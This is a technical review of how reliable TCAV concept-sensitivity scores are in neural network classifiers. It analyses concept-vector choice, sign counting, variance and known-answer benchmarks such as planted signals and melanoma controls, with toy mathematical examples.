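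Most of the error arises in the layers after the component. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function and almost uncorrelated with it. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations, from GPT-2 models. Although layer normalisation was a plausible source of the error, removing it did not make attribution patching significantly more accurate.

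Errors of this size may not affect a sign count, because an estimate has the right sign whenever its error is smaller than the effect. But some estimates do have the wrong sign. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares estimated and measured effects in models that control robots. For one of these models, π0.5, the correlation between the two was 0.09, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the type of change with the largest positive estimate had a negative measured effect.

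TCAV may be more exposed to such errors than these experiments suggest, because the experiments mostly involve patching single heads or neurons, whereas adding a concept vector changes a whole layer's activations at once. Kramár and colleagues cite a conjecture that gradients are less accurate for whole layers because larger changes have more non-linear effects.

Testing more pictures might not help either. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that a component's error tends to recur across prompts, often with the same sign, so averaging doesn't remove it, but it can in principle be corrected. They measured the exact effects on a few prompts, calculated each component's average error, and added it to the estimates for new prompts. This cut the error in the average effects by 75 to 79% for factual recall but increased it by 52%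 for another task in one of the same models, probably because they had measured components mainly on prompts with large estimates, where the errors were not typical.

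## Is the fault in the count or in the concept vector?

Most of the failures described so far would occur even with a perfect concept vector. A competing explanation is that the main fault is in the vector. If the vector points in the wrong direction, every concept sensitivity measures the effect of the wrong change to the activation, and no way of summarising the sensitivities can correct this error.

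A layer with two numbers is enough to show how this happens. Let $s$ be the amount of stripes in a picture and $d$ its brightness, which varies independently of the stripes. Suppose the layer outputs

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

A classifier for stripes can't use $x_1$ alone, because a bright picture without stripes also has a high $x_1$. Subtracting $x_2$ cancels the brightness and leaves $s$, so the best weights are proportional to (1, −1). But adding stripes to a picture changes only $x_1$, so it moves the activation along (1, 0).

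Now let the zebra logit be $x_1 + 2x_2$, which has the gradient (1, 2) everywhere. The two vectors give sensitivities with opposite signs:

$$(1, 2) \cdot (1, -1) = -1 \qquad\qquad (1, 2) \cdot (1, 0) = +1$$

In terms of stripes and brightness, the logit is $s + 3d$, so one more unit of stripes raises it by 1. The vector (1, 0) gives this true effect. The classifier's vector gives stripes a sign-count score of 0, even though they raise the logit in every picture.

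The gradient is correct here. A step along (1, −1) adds stripes, which raises the logit by 2, and removes brightness, which lowers it by 3. The derivative for making a picture stripier and darker at once is therefore −1. The count isn't at fault either, since the average sensitivity is also −1.

### Filters and patterns

The classifier's weights are known as a filter, and the direction in which the concept moves the activation as a pattern. Haufe and colleagues drew this distinction in 2014 for brain imaging. For a filter $w$ fitted by linear regression and a pattern $p$,

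$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1} p$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of everything in the activation that varies for reasons other than the concept. As *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) explains, the filter turns away from directions with a lot of unrelated variation. The two vectors are sure to coincide only if that variation is equally large in all directions.

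It doesn't take much unrelated variation to reverse a sign. In the example, let brightness have variance $b$, and add independent noise with variance $e$ to each of the two numbers. The filter is then proportional to $(b + e, -b)$, and the sensitivity is proportional to

$$(b + e) - 2b = e - b$$

It is negative as soon as brightness varies more than the noise.

The same paper shows that the distinction also matters when deleting a concept from a layer. If we remove the component along the filter (1, −1), both numbers become $s/2 + d$, which still carries information about stripes. Removing the component along the pattern (1, 0) leaves only $d$.

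Switching from a support vector machine to logistic regression may not change much. *Probing the Probes* (2025) notes that when a flat boundary can separate the two groups perfectly, unregularised logistic regression converges towards the same direction as a support vector machine. Such a boundary is easy to find with a hundred training pictures and thousands of dimensions.

Regularisation, the penalty that keeps the weights small, has a larger effect. In *Concept Activation Vectors*, Schnoor and colleagues show that when the concept and non-concept sets are the same size and the penalty is strong enough, ridge regression gives nearly the same direction as the pattern, which is the average concept activation minus the average non-concept activation. The penalty, which many analysts leave at its default, therefore affects whether the concept vector is closer to a filter or to a pattern.

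### Does the pattern do better in trained networks?

*Navigating Neural Space* (ICLR 2025) gives the main argument for patterns. Pahde and colleagues fit each activation entry as a linear function of the concept label and use the slopes as the concept vector. They prove that for yes-or-no labels, this vector equals the average activation with the concept minus the average without it.

They tested it on three sets of images in which they controlled the concept. They added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma pictures in a skin-cancer collection and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group. The third set, FunnyBirds, contains ten classes of synthetic birds. One body part defines each class, and the other parts are random.

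For each concept, the true direction was defined as the difference in activations between paired pictures that differed only in the concept. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an image network, the pattern was closer to this direction than the support vector machine's filter was. The filter was better at separating pictures with the concept from pictures without it.

The test nearly guarantees this result, since the true direction is the difference between activations with and without the concept. But TCAV needs this same direction for its score to describe what happens when a picture gains stripes. Pahde and colleagues recommend the filter for deciding whether a picture has stripes.

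They then computed sign-count scores for the part that defines each bird class and reported their average distance from 0.5. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the pattern reached the maximum distance of 0.5, and the four kinds of filter scored lower. In ResNet18, every method reached the maximum.

This measure is weaker than it looks because it ignores direction. A score of 0 would mean, wrongly, that a class's defining part counts against the class, yet 0 is as far from 0.5 as the correct score of 1. The tie in ResNet18 may also have a trivial cause. If the activations came from after the last non-linear step, only a linear head remained, and every vector, even a random one, would score 0 or 1.

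Their experiment on removing shortcuts is better evidence because it doesn't use the count. They retrained networks with a penalty on the squared sensitivity to the timestamp, then used a heatmap method to measure how much of the prediction still came from the timestamp. In VGG16, the share fell from 62% to 26% with the pattern, but only to 54–60% with the filters. But in ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0, it fell by no more than three percentage points with any vector.

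### Rescaling a single channel

Patterns have another advantage, which follows from a proof in the same paper. Multiplying one entry of the activation by 10 multiplies that entry of the pattern by 10, but divides the corresponding weight of an unpenalised logistic regression by 10. Rescaling a whole layer doesn't affect sign counts, but rescaling a single channel can change them if the concept vector is a filter rather than a pattern.

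Suppose the gradient is (2, −1) and both the filter and the pattern are (1, 1), so that the sensitivity is 1. Now multiply the first number by 10 and let the next layer divide it by 10 again, so that no prediction changes. The gradient becomes (0.2, −1). The filter becomes (0.1, 1) and the pattern (10, 1):

$$(0.2, -1) \cdot (0.1, 1) = -0.98 \qquad\qquad (0.2, -1) \cdot (10, 1) = 1$$

The filter's score drops from 1 to 0, although the network still computes the same thing. Standardising the activations before fitting the classifier would prevent this. Pahde and colleagues found that such scaling brought filters closer to the true direction, but the pattern was closer still.

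### Does the choice of classifier explain the unstable scores?

Aslam and colleagues extend the diagnosis to variance, which they attribute to the choice of classifier. They compared support vector machines with pattern vectors, usually using 30 vectors per concept. They tested three image networks on celebrity portraits (CelebA), skin lesions (ISIC), synthetic shapes (SCDB) and everyday photographs (ImageNet), and RoBERTa on Wikipedia comments. The average standard deviation of the score was lower with pattern vectors in 11 of the 13 combinations of network and dataset. On skin lesions, for example, it fell from 0.27 to 0.11 in ResNet-50 and from 0.31 to 0.23 in DenseNet-121.

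Their necktie experiment isolates the effect of the concept vector especially well. In the last block of Inception v3, support vector machines gave an almost even mix of 0s and 1s. One step later, after the network had averaged each channel over all positions, the same kind of classifier gave 1 every time. The head is linear at both points and computes the same logit, so the gradient can't explain the difference. The classifier in the last block had a separate weight for every channel at every position, so it had many more ways to separate the same few hundred pictures.

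Martin had found a similar improvement in 2019. For stripes and zebras at a late layer of Inception v3, the standard deviation of the score was 0.28 with the original classifier, 0.17 with an average of 100 such classifiers, and 0.09 with the difference of averages. The average score with the last method was 0.56, so the steadier result was still little evidence of whether stripes matter for zebras.

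But the variance plateau that Wenkmann and Garreau found is not limited to one kind of classifier. Their fitted curves for ResNet-50 imply the following standard deviations for a single run with unlimited random pictures:

| Layer | Support vector machine | Logistic regression | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.055 | 0.037 | 0.018 |
| Third | 0.073 | 0.024 | 0.012 |

In the third layer, the fitted variance of the difference of averages falls to practically zero as the number of random pictures grows, but the variance of the score remains at 0.012, which is what we would expect from borderline inputs and the count. The remaining variance is much larger, 0.073, with support vector machines, whose vectors kept varying however many random pictures the analyst added. Most of the instability with the default classifier in this network therefore seems to come from the vector.

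That isn't true everywhere. At the input layer of the income predictor, the difference of averages still leaves a standard deviation of about 0.14, compared with about 0.28 for the support vector machine. Changing the classifier also doesn't fix the effectively random signs that Schnoor and colleagues describe at neutral inputs.

A stable vector can also be wrong. In the example with stripes and brightness, a classifier finds (1, −1) in every run, so its score is always 0. The difference of averages is less stable here, because the striped pictures may happen to be brighter or darker than the others. If $s$ is 1 in the striped pictures and 0 in the rest, and the striped pictures are brighter by $g$ on average, the sensitivity is $1 + 3g$. With 50 pictures in each group and a standard deviation of 5 for brightness, the sensitivity has the wrong sign in about 37% of runs. With 5,000 in each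 group, that almost never happens, while the classifier's vector is still wrong every time.

### Agreement between layers

Aslam and colleagues compare each layer's scores with those of the penultimate layer, measuring agreement as 1 minus the average absolute difference. For the Wikipedia comments, agreement at the five earlier layers was 1.00 throughout with patterns and between 0.44 and 0.70 with support vector machines. Across the image networks, agreement was higher with patterns in 41 of 60 comparisons and lower in 17.

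Arithmetic guarantees some of this agreement. Averaging over positions is linear, so applying it to the difference of averages before the step gives the difference of averages after it. The two difference vectors therefore have the same effect on the logit. Filters don't have this property, as the necktie scores show.

The guarantee no longer holds once there is a non-linear step in between. On ImageNet, patterns agreed better than support vector machines in only 6 of 15 comparisons. In ResNet-50, one block before the last, agreement was 0.66 with patterns and 0.93 with support vector machines. Aslam and colleagues suggest that the difference of averages may be the worse vector for such a complex task, and recommend the support vector machine there. But agreement alone can't show which vector is better, because two layers can give the same wrong answer.

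Nicolson and colleagues explain why even good vectors are inconsistent between layers. They call vectors in two layers consistent if, for every input, adding the first vector to the earlier layer's activation changes the later layer's activation by exactly the second vector. They prove that this requires the computation between the layers to be a linear function plus a function that is unchanged when the first vector is added to its input, which is unlikely in a trained network. When they used gradient descent to search for the best matching vector in a ResNet-50, some mismatch always remained.

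A small step $v$ in the earlier layer becomes $J(x)v$ in the later one, where $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives between the layers at input $x$. By the chain rule, the sensitivities at the two layers would be identical if the analyst used $J(x)v$ as the later vector. But $J(x)$ varies between pictures, and TCAV uses one later vector for all of them, so the sensitivities can differ.

Nicolson and colleagues measured the disagreement by checking how many layers gave a score on the same side of the random vectors' average. Their consistency measure is 1 if all layers are on one side and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.84 on Elements, their synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes, and 0.87 on a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts. Yet 23% of the Elements results and 14% of the ImageNet results were at or below 0.5, meaning at least a quarter of the layers were on the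 opposite side from the rest. In one Elements network, "cross" counted for the class "solid red squares" at one layer and against it at the next, although classifiers detected shapes with over 93% accuracy at both.

### What is the vector supposed to stand for?

The pattern can be wrong if the pictures with and without the concept also differ systematically in some other way. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) assumes, in its model of a single concept, that the unrelated variation is independent of whether the concept is present. If the striped pictures are systematically darker, by 0.5 on average, the difference of averages is (0.5, −0.5) and the sensitivity is −0.5. Adding more pictures of the same kind won't correct the sign.

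Nicolson and colleagues call a concept vector entangled if it also represents another concept. They trained networks on three versions of the Elements dataset. In the first, colours and shapes were independent; in the second, only triangles could be red; and in the third, red and triangles always occurred together. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" grew more similar with each version, and in the third they were nearly as similar as two vectors for the same concept. The vector for "red" also tended to point away from those for "blue" and "green". Entanglement can give a high score to a concept that the network doesn't need.

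A concept vector can also depend on position, because in a convolutional network it has separate entries for each place in the image. When Nicolson and colleagues used examples with stripes only on the left, the entries for the right side were close to zero, so gradients there hardly affected the score. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the vector trained on left-hand stripes scored high, while the score for right-hand stripes often did not differ significantly from those of random vectors. This dependence can be useful to an analyst who wants to know about position, but it is misleading if the examples happen to be centred and the analyst calls the result "stripes".

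The comparison pictures matter as much as the concept pictures. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) illustrates this with film reviews. Comparing "This film is wonderful" with "This film is awful" contrasts praise with criticism, but comparing it with "This film lasts two hours" contrasts an opinion with no opinion. Either difference could be labelled "positive sentiment".

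In the formula for the pattern, any change in the average non-concept activation shifts the vector by the same amount in the opposite direction. Schnoor and colleagues present a worst case, an adversarial attack that uses a manipulated vector to raise or lower the scores of chosen classes.

Nicolson and colleagues found a medical case in a network that detects melanoma. Classifiers for the clinical concepts were only 50 to 65% accurate when the comparison set was random skin pictures. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75% when the set was pictures that doctors had labelled as lacking the feature. But vectors with opposite meanings, such as regular and irregular vascular structures, then often became each other's closest match, probably because both pointed away from the same pictures and so partly meant "has visible vascular structures". Many of the scores were consistent across layers and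 fitted medical expectations, but Nicolson and colleagues concluded that nobody should interpret them.

### What a perfect vector would leave unsolved

Suppose the analyst knows the pattern (1, 0) exactly, and every zebra picture has $s = 3$ and $d = 0$. The next table applies both vectors to five possible zebra logits. The last column shows how much the stripes change the logit, compared with the same picture without them.

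| Zebra logit | Sensitivity, filter (1, −1) | Sensitivity, pattern (1, 0) | Score with the pattern | Effect of the stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + 2x_2$ | −1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| $2x_2$ | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $0.001x_1$ | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.003 |
| $\min(x_1, 1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $4x_1 - x_1^2$ | −2 | −2 | 0 | 3 |

The perfect vector corrects the sign in the first row. In the second, it removes a spurious negative sensitivity, but the count still gives the resulting zero a score of 0. In the other three rows, the score remains 1 for a negligible effect and 0 where the response has levelled off or passed its peak.

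A perfect concept vector would also eliminate the variation between runs, because it would not need refitting, so even borderline inputs would keep the same sign. Real vectors come from finite sets of pictures, so better ones can reduce this variation but not eliminate it.

An analyst can check for some of these errors by computing the score twice, once with a classifier's weights as the concept vector and once with the difference of averages from the same pictures. In the first row, the two scores are 0 and 1, which shows the problem with the vector. In the last row, both scores are 0, and only a larger change to the activation would show that the stripes had raised the logit.

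## Does the score give the right answer when the answer is known?

The formula for the logit made it easy to work out what stripes did in the invented zebra networks. Nobody has such a formula for a trained network, but researchers can build a network so that they control how much it relies on a concept, then check whether an explanation method recovers that reliance.

An experimenter can create a case with a known answer by replacing the trained weights with random numbers or training on shuffled labels, so that the network has learned nothing about how any concept relates to the class. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, describe earlier experiments in which some saliency maps looked the same after the weights were randomised, so those maps can't have shown what the network had learned. An experimenter can also plant a signal, for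 example by writing a word on every training picture of one class. The word predicts the class, so the network usually learns to use it, and a good method should detect this. A third option is to train one network that needs a concept and another that doesn't, then compare their scores.

Under a linear head, a sign-count score can only be 0 or 1, whatever the weights are, so even a network with random weights gets one of these extreme scores. Only an average over many such networks would be near 0.5.

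### Captions and pasted dogs

In the paper that introduced TCAV, Kim and colleagues tested it with planted captions. They wrote a word on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks. For the first network, the caption always named the right class. For the others, a random word such as "rabbit" replaced the correct caption in some of the pictures, or in all of them for the last network. They measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to estimate how much it relied on the picture itself. They then fitted one concept vector to the pictures and, after shuffling all the pixels outside the caption, another to the captions.

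The scores tracked the networks' accuracy on images without captions. For cabs, the networks did well without captions at every noise level, and the picture concept scored high. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did the picture concept's score. When 50 people judged two of the networks from saliency maps, they identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing.

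This is evidence that the count can detect a change in what a network relies on, but the known answer is only approximate. High accuracy without captions shows that the picture is enough, but the network may still use the caption. Suppose the cab logit is $\min(i + c, 1)$, where $i$ is the evidence from the picture and $c$ the evidence from the caption, and both equal 1. Removing either one leaves the logit at 1, so someone who removed only captions would wrongly conclude that the picture matters more.

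Yang and Kim's benchmark, BAM, removes both. They pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, making 1,000 pictures for each of 100 object-scene combinations. They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects cut the object network's accuracy to about 10%, which is chance for ten classes, but did not lower the scene network's accuracy. Removing the scenes had the opposite effect. The objects therefore matter to the object network and hardly at all to the scene network.

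A method's model contrast score is the difference between the importance it gives a concept in a network that needs the concept and in one that doesn't:

$$\text{MCS} = G(f_1) - G(f_2)$$

Here $f_1$ is the network that needs the concept more, and $G$ is an importance between 0 and 1. Yang and Kim use a difference because otherwise a method that gave everything low importance would look excellent on the scene network. For TCAV, $G$ is the sign-count score averaged over the layers that pass a significance test. TCAV had the highest contrast of the methods they tested, just ahead of Grad-CAM.

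They also trained ten scene networks, the first on pictures with dogs in only one scene class, the second with dogs in two, and so on up to all ten. The bamboo forests always contained a dog, so dogs were a perfect clue to that class for the first network and useless for the last. TCAV's contrast scores correlated more closely than any other method's with the accuracy lost on bamboo forests without dogs. However, the loss was 14 to 21 percentage points with dogs in up to six classes and at most 2 points with dogs in seven or more, so a method could get a high correlation just by separating these two groups.

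The contrast score also treats 0 as "unimportant", whereas an analyst would read a sign-count score of 0 as consistent opposition. On the analyst's reading, the ideal result would be 1 for the object network and 0.5 for the scene network, a contrast of only 0.5. A score of 0 for the scene network would earn the maximum contrast of 1. That 0 might even have the correct sign, because Yang and Kim found that the scene network usually became more confident when they removed the object. The object therefore counted slightly against the scene, but a sign count doesn't measure the size of an effect.

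### Signals planted in X-rays

Kim also co-wrote a more critical test, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022). The researchers asked whether an engineer could discover that a medical network relies on something irrelevant. They trained networks to estimate a child's bone age from hand X-rays and planted a signal in one age group: a hospital's text tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background.

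To confirm that a network had learned the signal, they added it to X-rays that the network had assigned to other age groups and measured how often the prediction switched to the age group linked to the signal. They counted a network as relying on the signal if more than 85% of predictions switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every signal and class. This is a better check than accuracy on the training task because it measures the effect of adding the signal.

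Adebayo and colleagues refitted each concept vector 100 times. When they tested the planted signal as a concept, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but was less reliable at detecting the blur. It also gave fewer false alarms on normal networks than saliency maps did. To simulate an engineer who doesn't suspect the hospital tag and so doesn't test for it, they compared normal and tag-reliant networks using only clinical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, and found no significant difference between the scores.

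That failure would occur with any summary of the sensitivities, since TCAV only scores the concepts an analyst supplies. The result for blur is more worrying because the analyst did supply that concept, and blurring the background changed most of the predictions. The experiment doesn't establish whether the concept vector or the count was at fault.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. Some saw a network that relied on a planted signal. Its median rating was 4 among participants given no explanation, 3 among those shown TCAV scores, and 2 among those shown TCAV scores and warned about possible irrelevant signals. No other explanation method led participants to reject the flawed network, even with the warning.

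TCAV did fairly well in these early tests, but the tests were easy for a score that counts signs. The planted signals had large effects in a known direction, so the score mostly had to get the sign right.

### Classifiers trained to detect a single structure

Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, replaced artificial signals with structures that doctors look for in magnified photographs of skin lesions. A standard melanoma checklist includes seven of these structures. Rahman and colleagues trained 16 networks, called matched controls, to detect one structure each instead of melanoma. They trained three ResNet-50s and one vision transformer for each of four structures: the pigment network (a mesh of brown lines), vascular structures (visible blood vessels), pigmentation, and regression structures (areas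 where the lesion has faded).

A network can seem to detect one structure while using another that tends to occur with it. To avoid this confusion, Rahman and colleagues paired each picture that had a high value for the target structure with one that had a low value but similar values for the other six. The two groups differed by 2.14 to 4.17 standard deviations in the target and by at most 0.158 in any of the other six. A separate model supplied these values because the pictures had no expert labels for the structures.

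They tested their own version of TCAV in eight setups per network, combining two layers, two ways of choosing concept pictures and two sets of target images. To pass, the target concept had to have the highest average score of the seven concepts, and differ significantly from random vectors, in at least six setups. They also ran Captum's version with its default settings at the later of the two layers, but on only three of the matched controls.

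The main method compared with TCAV was an audit with generated images. Rahman and colleagues trained a diffusion model to produce pictures of skin lesions, with an adjustable setting for each structure. The audit raises one setting from 0 to 1, holds the others fixed, and records the change in the classifier's logit. The last method was a plain regression of the logits on the estimated structures in real pictures.

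The agreement columns in the table give the average rank correlation between two networks' results, where 1 means the same order.

| Method | Targets recovered | Agreement, same architecture, new seed | Agreement, different classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV, own version | 11 of 16 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| TCAV, Captum | 0 of 3 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Generated-image audit | 16 of 16 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Regression on real pictures | 16 of 16 | 0.98 | 0.65 |

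Random guessing would pick the right concept one time in seven, so getting 11 of 16 right shows that the scores carry information. But the test was fairly easy: the matching had removed most of the correlations that normally distort a regression, and the regression identified every target.

The low agreement between seeds is probably the more serious result for an analyst. Two networks that differed only in the random numbers used in training got quite different TCAV profiles. The audit gave them similar profiles, which suggests that they hadn't learned different things. Rahman and colleagues add that stability doesn't prove validity, since the regression was the most stable method and its results still differed from the audit's on what the real melanoma classifiers used.

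### How much of this was the count's fault?

95.8% of Captum's scores were exactly 0 or 1. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the linear head that follows the last layer of ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0, which allows only those two values. They say this explains part of TCAV's weak recovery and that pattern vectors might do better. They also say the failure applies only to the implementations and layers they studied.

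The linear head can't explain most of the failures of their own version, though. TCAV recovered 11 of the 12 targets in the ResNet-50s but none of the four in the vision transformers, which have a normalisation step between the last layer and the head. The linear head also doesn't explain all of Captum's extreme scores. They ran Captum on 13 networks, including seven melanoma classifiers, two of which were vision transformers. These two should have supplied at least 15% of the scores, but only 4.2% of all scores fell between 0 and 1, so most of the transformers' scores must also have been exactly 0 or 1.

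Part of the problem with the transformers may be how the vector was fitted. In the standard design, the head uses only one of the 197 positions in the last layer. Rahman and colleagues averaged the activations over all positions before fitting the vector, so it mostly describes positions that the head doesn't use. If this is part of the problem, a better summary of the sensitivities wouldn't fix it.

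However, the count alone might have recovered fewer than 11 targets. When concepts tied for the highest average score, Rahman and colleagues ranked them by the cosine between the gradient and the concept vector. This cosine contains the information about size that the count discards. Ties are likely in the last layer of a ResNet-50, where every run scores 0 or 1.

They also found an error in Captum 0.9.0 that made it report classifier accuracy of about 50%, no better than guessing, even for two perfectly separable groups. The error doesn't affect the scores, and the current code handles this case correctly, but an analyst with version 0.9.0 can't use the reported accuracy to check a concept vector.

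### A network that has learned nothing

As a negative control, Rahman and colleagues trained a network on shuffled melanoma labels. They had decided in advance that its largest effect should be less than 25% of the typical largest effect in the real melanoma classifiers. It was 83% with TCAV and 89% with Captum. By these scores, the network trained on shuffled labels depended on the seven structures almost as much as networks that could diagnose melanoma.

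The audit's figure was far lower, at 2%, mostly because the shuffled-label network's logits were on a smaller scale. On real pictures, their standard deviation was 0.12, compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for the melanoma classifiers. After Rahman and colleagues divided each network's effects by the standard deviation of its logits, the audit's figure rose to 47%, which also exceeds the limit.

The count ignores scale, so it doesn't reflect the tiny range of the logits, which was the clearest evidence here that the network had learned almost nothing.

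One negative control is also too few. Rahman and colleagues trained 17 more shuffled-label networks, and the audit's pass rule would have accepted four of the 18 as pigmentation detectors and one as a pigment-network detector. They did not run TCAV on the new networks, so TCAV's rate of false passes is unknown. Dividing the target's lead over the next concept by the standard deviation of the logits worked better for the audit. This separated all the pigment-network and vascular controls, and all but one of the pigmentation controls, from the shuffled-label networks. For regression structures, the lead was close to zero, so the four passes there are weak evidence.

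### When the known answer is wrong

Before the matched controls, Rahman and colleagues first tested the audit on a network they had trained to separate the quarter of pictures with the most "blue-whitish veil" from the quarter with the least. The audit did not identify veil as the target in any of its four sets of generated pictures, so it was invalid under the rule they had set in advance.

The control was mainly at fault. Almost no picture had a noticeable veil, and only 41 of 33,126 had an estimated veil value of at least 0.5. The two groups differed by 0.33 standard deviations in veil but by 1.22 in vascular structures, so the network had probably learned to detect something other than veil. The audit's results fit this explanation, since the vascular and pigmentation knobs each raised the logit by 4.9, while the veil knob raised it by 1.2.

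TCAV passed the same control. Its concept pictures came from the same flawed veil values, so the concept vector and the network contained the same error. In general, a method can pass a known-answer test by repeating a mistake in the labels.

Rahman and colleagues designed the matched controls after seeing this failure, but they fixed the new pass rules before running the controls. The model that labelled the controls had also labelled the diffusion model's training pictures, which could have favoured the audit. They therefore built 12 more controls with labels from a second model, and the audit passed all of them. They left out regression structures, which had too few matching pictures, and the second model was trained on the same expert-labelled dataset as the first.

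The image edits also changed more than the structure they targeted. As measured by the second model, turning up pigmentation raised the veil by 7.2 standard deviations and pigmentation itself by 3.2. Three of the seven knobs changed another structure more than their own. Each result is therefore a response to a mixture of changes, and the 16 passes show that the mixture usually contained enough of the target to identify it.

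### Artifacts that the network never saw

An audit can also find reliance that isn't there. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer network on pictures without a microscope artifact, the visible edge of a lens. They then pasted the artifact into a growing share of the audit's melanoma pictures. The network couldn't have learned to associate the artifact with melanoma, so they expected an importance of zero. But concept vectors from both a linear classifier and the difference of averages gave the artifact substantial importance throughout.

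A repeat of the test used a timestamp, which appeared in no training picture, and a network that had learned to use the microscope artifact. In the audit pictures, timestamps occurred only together with that artifact. With the difference of averages, the timestamp received about 9% of the total importance. With the linear classifier, its share ranged from 0.5% to 11% across audit sets, although the network stayed the same.

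These percentages start from sign counts. For a sign-count score $q$, Rane and colleagues compute

$$I = \frac{|q - 0.5|}{0.5}$$

and divide the result by the sum over all 18 variables in the audit, which are nine artifacts and nine diagnoses. The formula folds the scale in the middle, so 0.1 and 0.9 both become 0.8.

Folding can make an irrelevant concept look important. If the concept's scores follow a bell curve around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, their average is neutral, but the folded scores average about 0.32. The problem is worse under a linear head, because every run gives 0 or 1 and both fold to 1. If all 18 variables scored 1, each would receive 5.6% of the total, whether or not the network used it. A share of 9% is therefore less than twice an even split. The reported shares vary around 5.6%, so this arithmetic can't be the whole explanation. The scores were also not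 near zero before they were divided by their total.

The true answer is also somewhat uncertain, because a network that never saw a lens edge has learned neither to use it as a shortcut nor to ignore it. The dark edge might shift the melanoma logit a little, perhaps because it resembles a dark lesion. If it shifted the logit in the same direction in most pictures, a score far from 0.5 would be correct about the sign of the effect but misleading about its importance. Measuring the logit before and after pasting in the artifact would settle this, but Rane and colleagues report no such measurement for this network.

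To test the scores under increasing reliance, they trained nine networks with the artifact in 10% to 90% of the melanoma pictures. The artifact's contribution to accuracy grew from 0.2 to 7.0 percentage points across these networks. Yet the folded scores from the difference of averages rose mostly between 0% and 10%, before the network relied much on the artifact. A sign count would be expected to do this, because it can barely rise further once nearly every sensitivity has the same sign.

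### Correlated concepts

Rane and colleagues attribute the false positives to correlations in the audit pictures. When most of the lens edges appear in melanoma pictures, the concept vector for "lens edge" points partly towards melanoma, so a step along the vector raises the melanoma logit.

The count makes this worse, as the toy network with the zebra logit $3g$ shows. Suppose 55% of the striped pictures contain grassland, compared with 50% of the others. With $s$ and $g$ equal to 1 or 0, the difference of averages for stripes is (1, 0.05), and the sensitivity is

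$$(0, 3) \cdot (1, 0.05) = 0.15$$

before scaling the vector to length one, which hardly changes it. The sensitivity to grassland itself is 3. If we divide up the total importance by sensitivity, stripes get about 5% and grassland 95%. By sign count, both score 1 and get half each.

As with the striped pictures that were systematically darker, adding more pictures of the same kind doesn't help, and the misleading score would look stable and pass a significance test. A linear classifier can avoid the error if stripes alone can separate the pictures, but both kinds of vector gave false positives in Rane and colleagues' experiments.

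The right answer is more certain in their simulation. They generated small pictures from a causal model with 100 concepts, 85 of which had no influence on the picture, so no network could depend on them. They trained 90 networks and measured each method's error on a scale from 0 to 1. At the layer before the output, their own method, ICON, had an error of 0.22, while the seven alternatives, including both kinds of concept vector, all had errors of at least 0.39. Part of that gap comes from a difference in units, because the true answer was a share of the layer's variance, which ICON estimates and a sign count does not.

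ICON splits the variation in a layer's activations among all the concepts and the outcome that the network predicts, and gives any shared part to the concept with the strongest link. In both skin-cancer tests, it assigned less than 1% to the artifact that the network had not learned. However, a weaker concept that the network does use can receive too little credit, because a stronger one gets whatever they share. In a hidden layer, ICON also measures what the network encodes, which need not affect the output.

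Rane and colleagues' audit of a network that predicts age from brain scans shows how correlation can mislead. They used linear probes rather than TCAV. These probes score a concept by how well a layer's activations predict it. Apart from age itself, employment status scored highest, which is unsurprising because older people are more often retired. But after accounting for age and seven other variables, the network's predictions had no significant link to employment.

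## Do integrated gradients along a concept vector do better?

A sign count gives a trace of influence the same vote as a large one, and it misses a response that has levelled off. Integrated gradients take in the slopes all the way from a baseline to the picture, and they also depend on how far apart the two are. For an input $x$ with entries $x_i$, a baseline $x'$ and an output $F$, Sundararajan and colleagues define the contribution of entry $i$ as

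$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\, dt$$

The integral is the average slope of $F$ with respect to entry $i$ along the straight line from baseline to input, and the factor in front is the distance the entry moves. The entries' contributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. Multiplying each activation by its gradient at the input takes less compute but lacks this property, as *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) points out for hidden units.

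Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, in *Best of both worlds*, adapted the method to concepts. With $a = f(x)$ for the activation, $a'$ for the baseline activation and $v$ for a concept vector of length one, their integrated concept sensitivity is

$$\text{ICS} = \big((a - a') \cdot v\big) \int_0^1 \nabla h_k\big(a' + t(a - a')\big) \cdot v \; dt$$

This score is the distance moved along the concept vector times the average concept sensitivity on the way. For a whole class, they average the scores instead of counting signs. They mostly take $h_k$ to be the class probability, so a score of 0.5 means a 50-percentage-point change in that probability.

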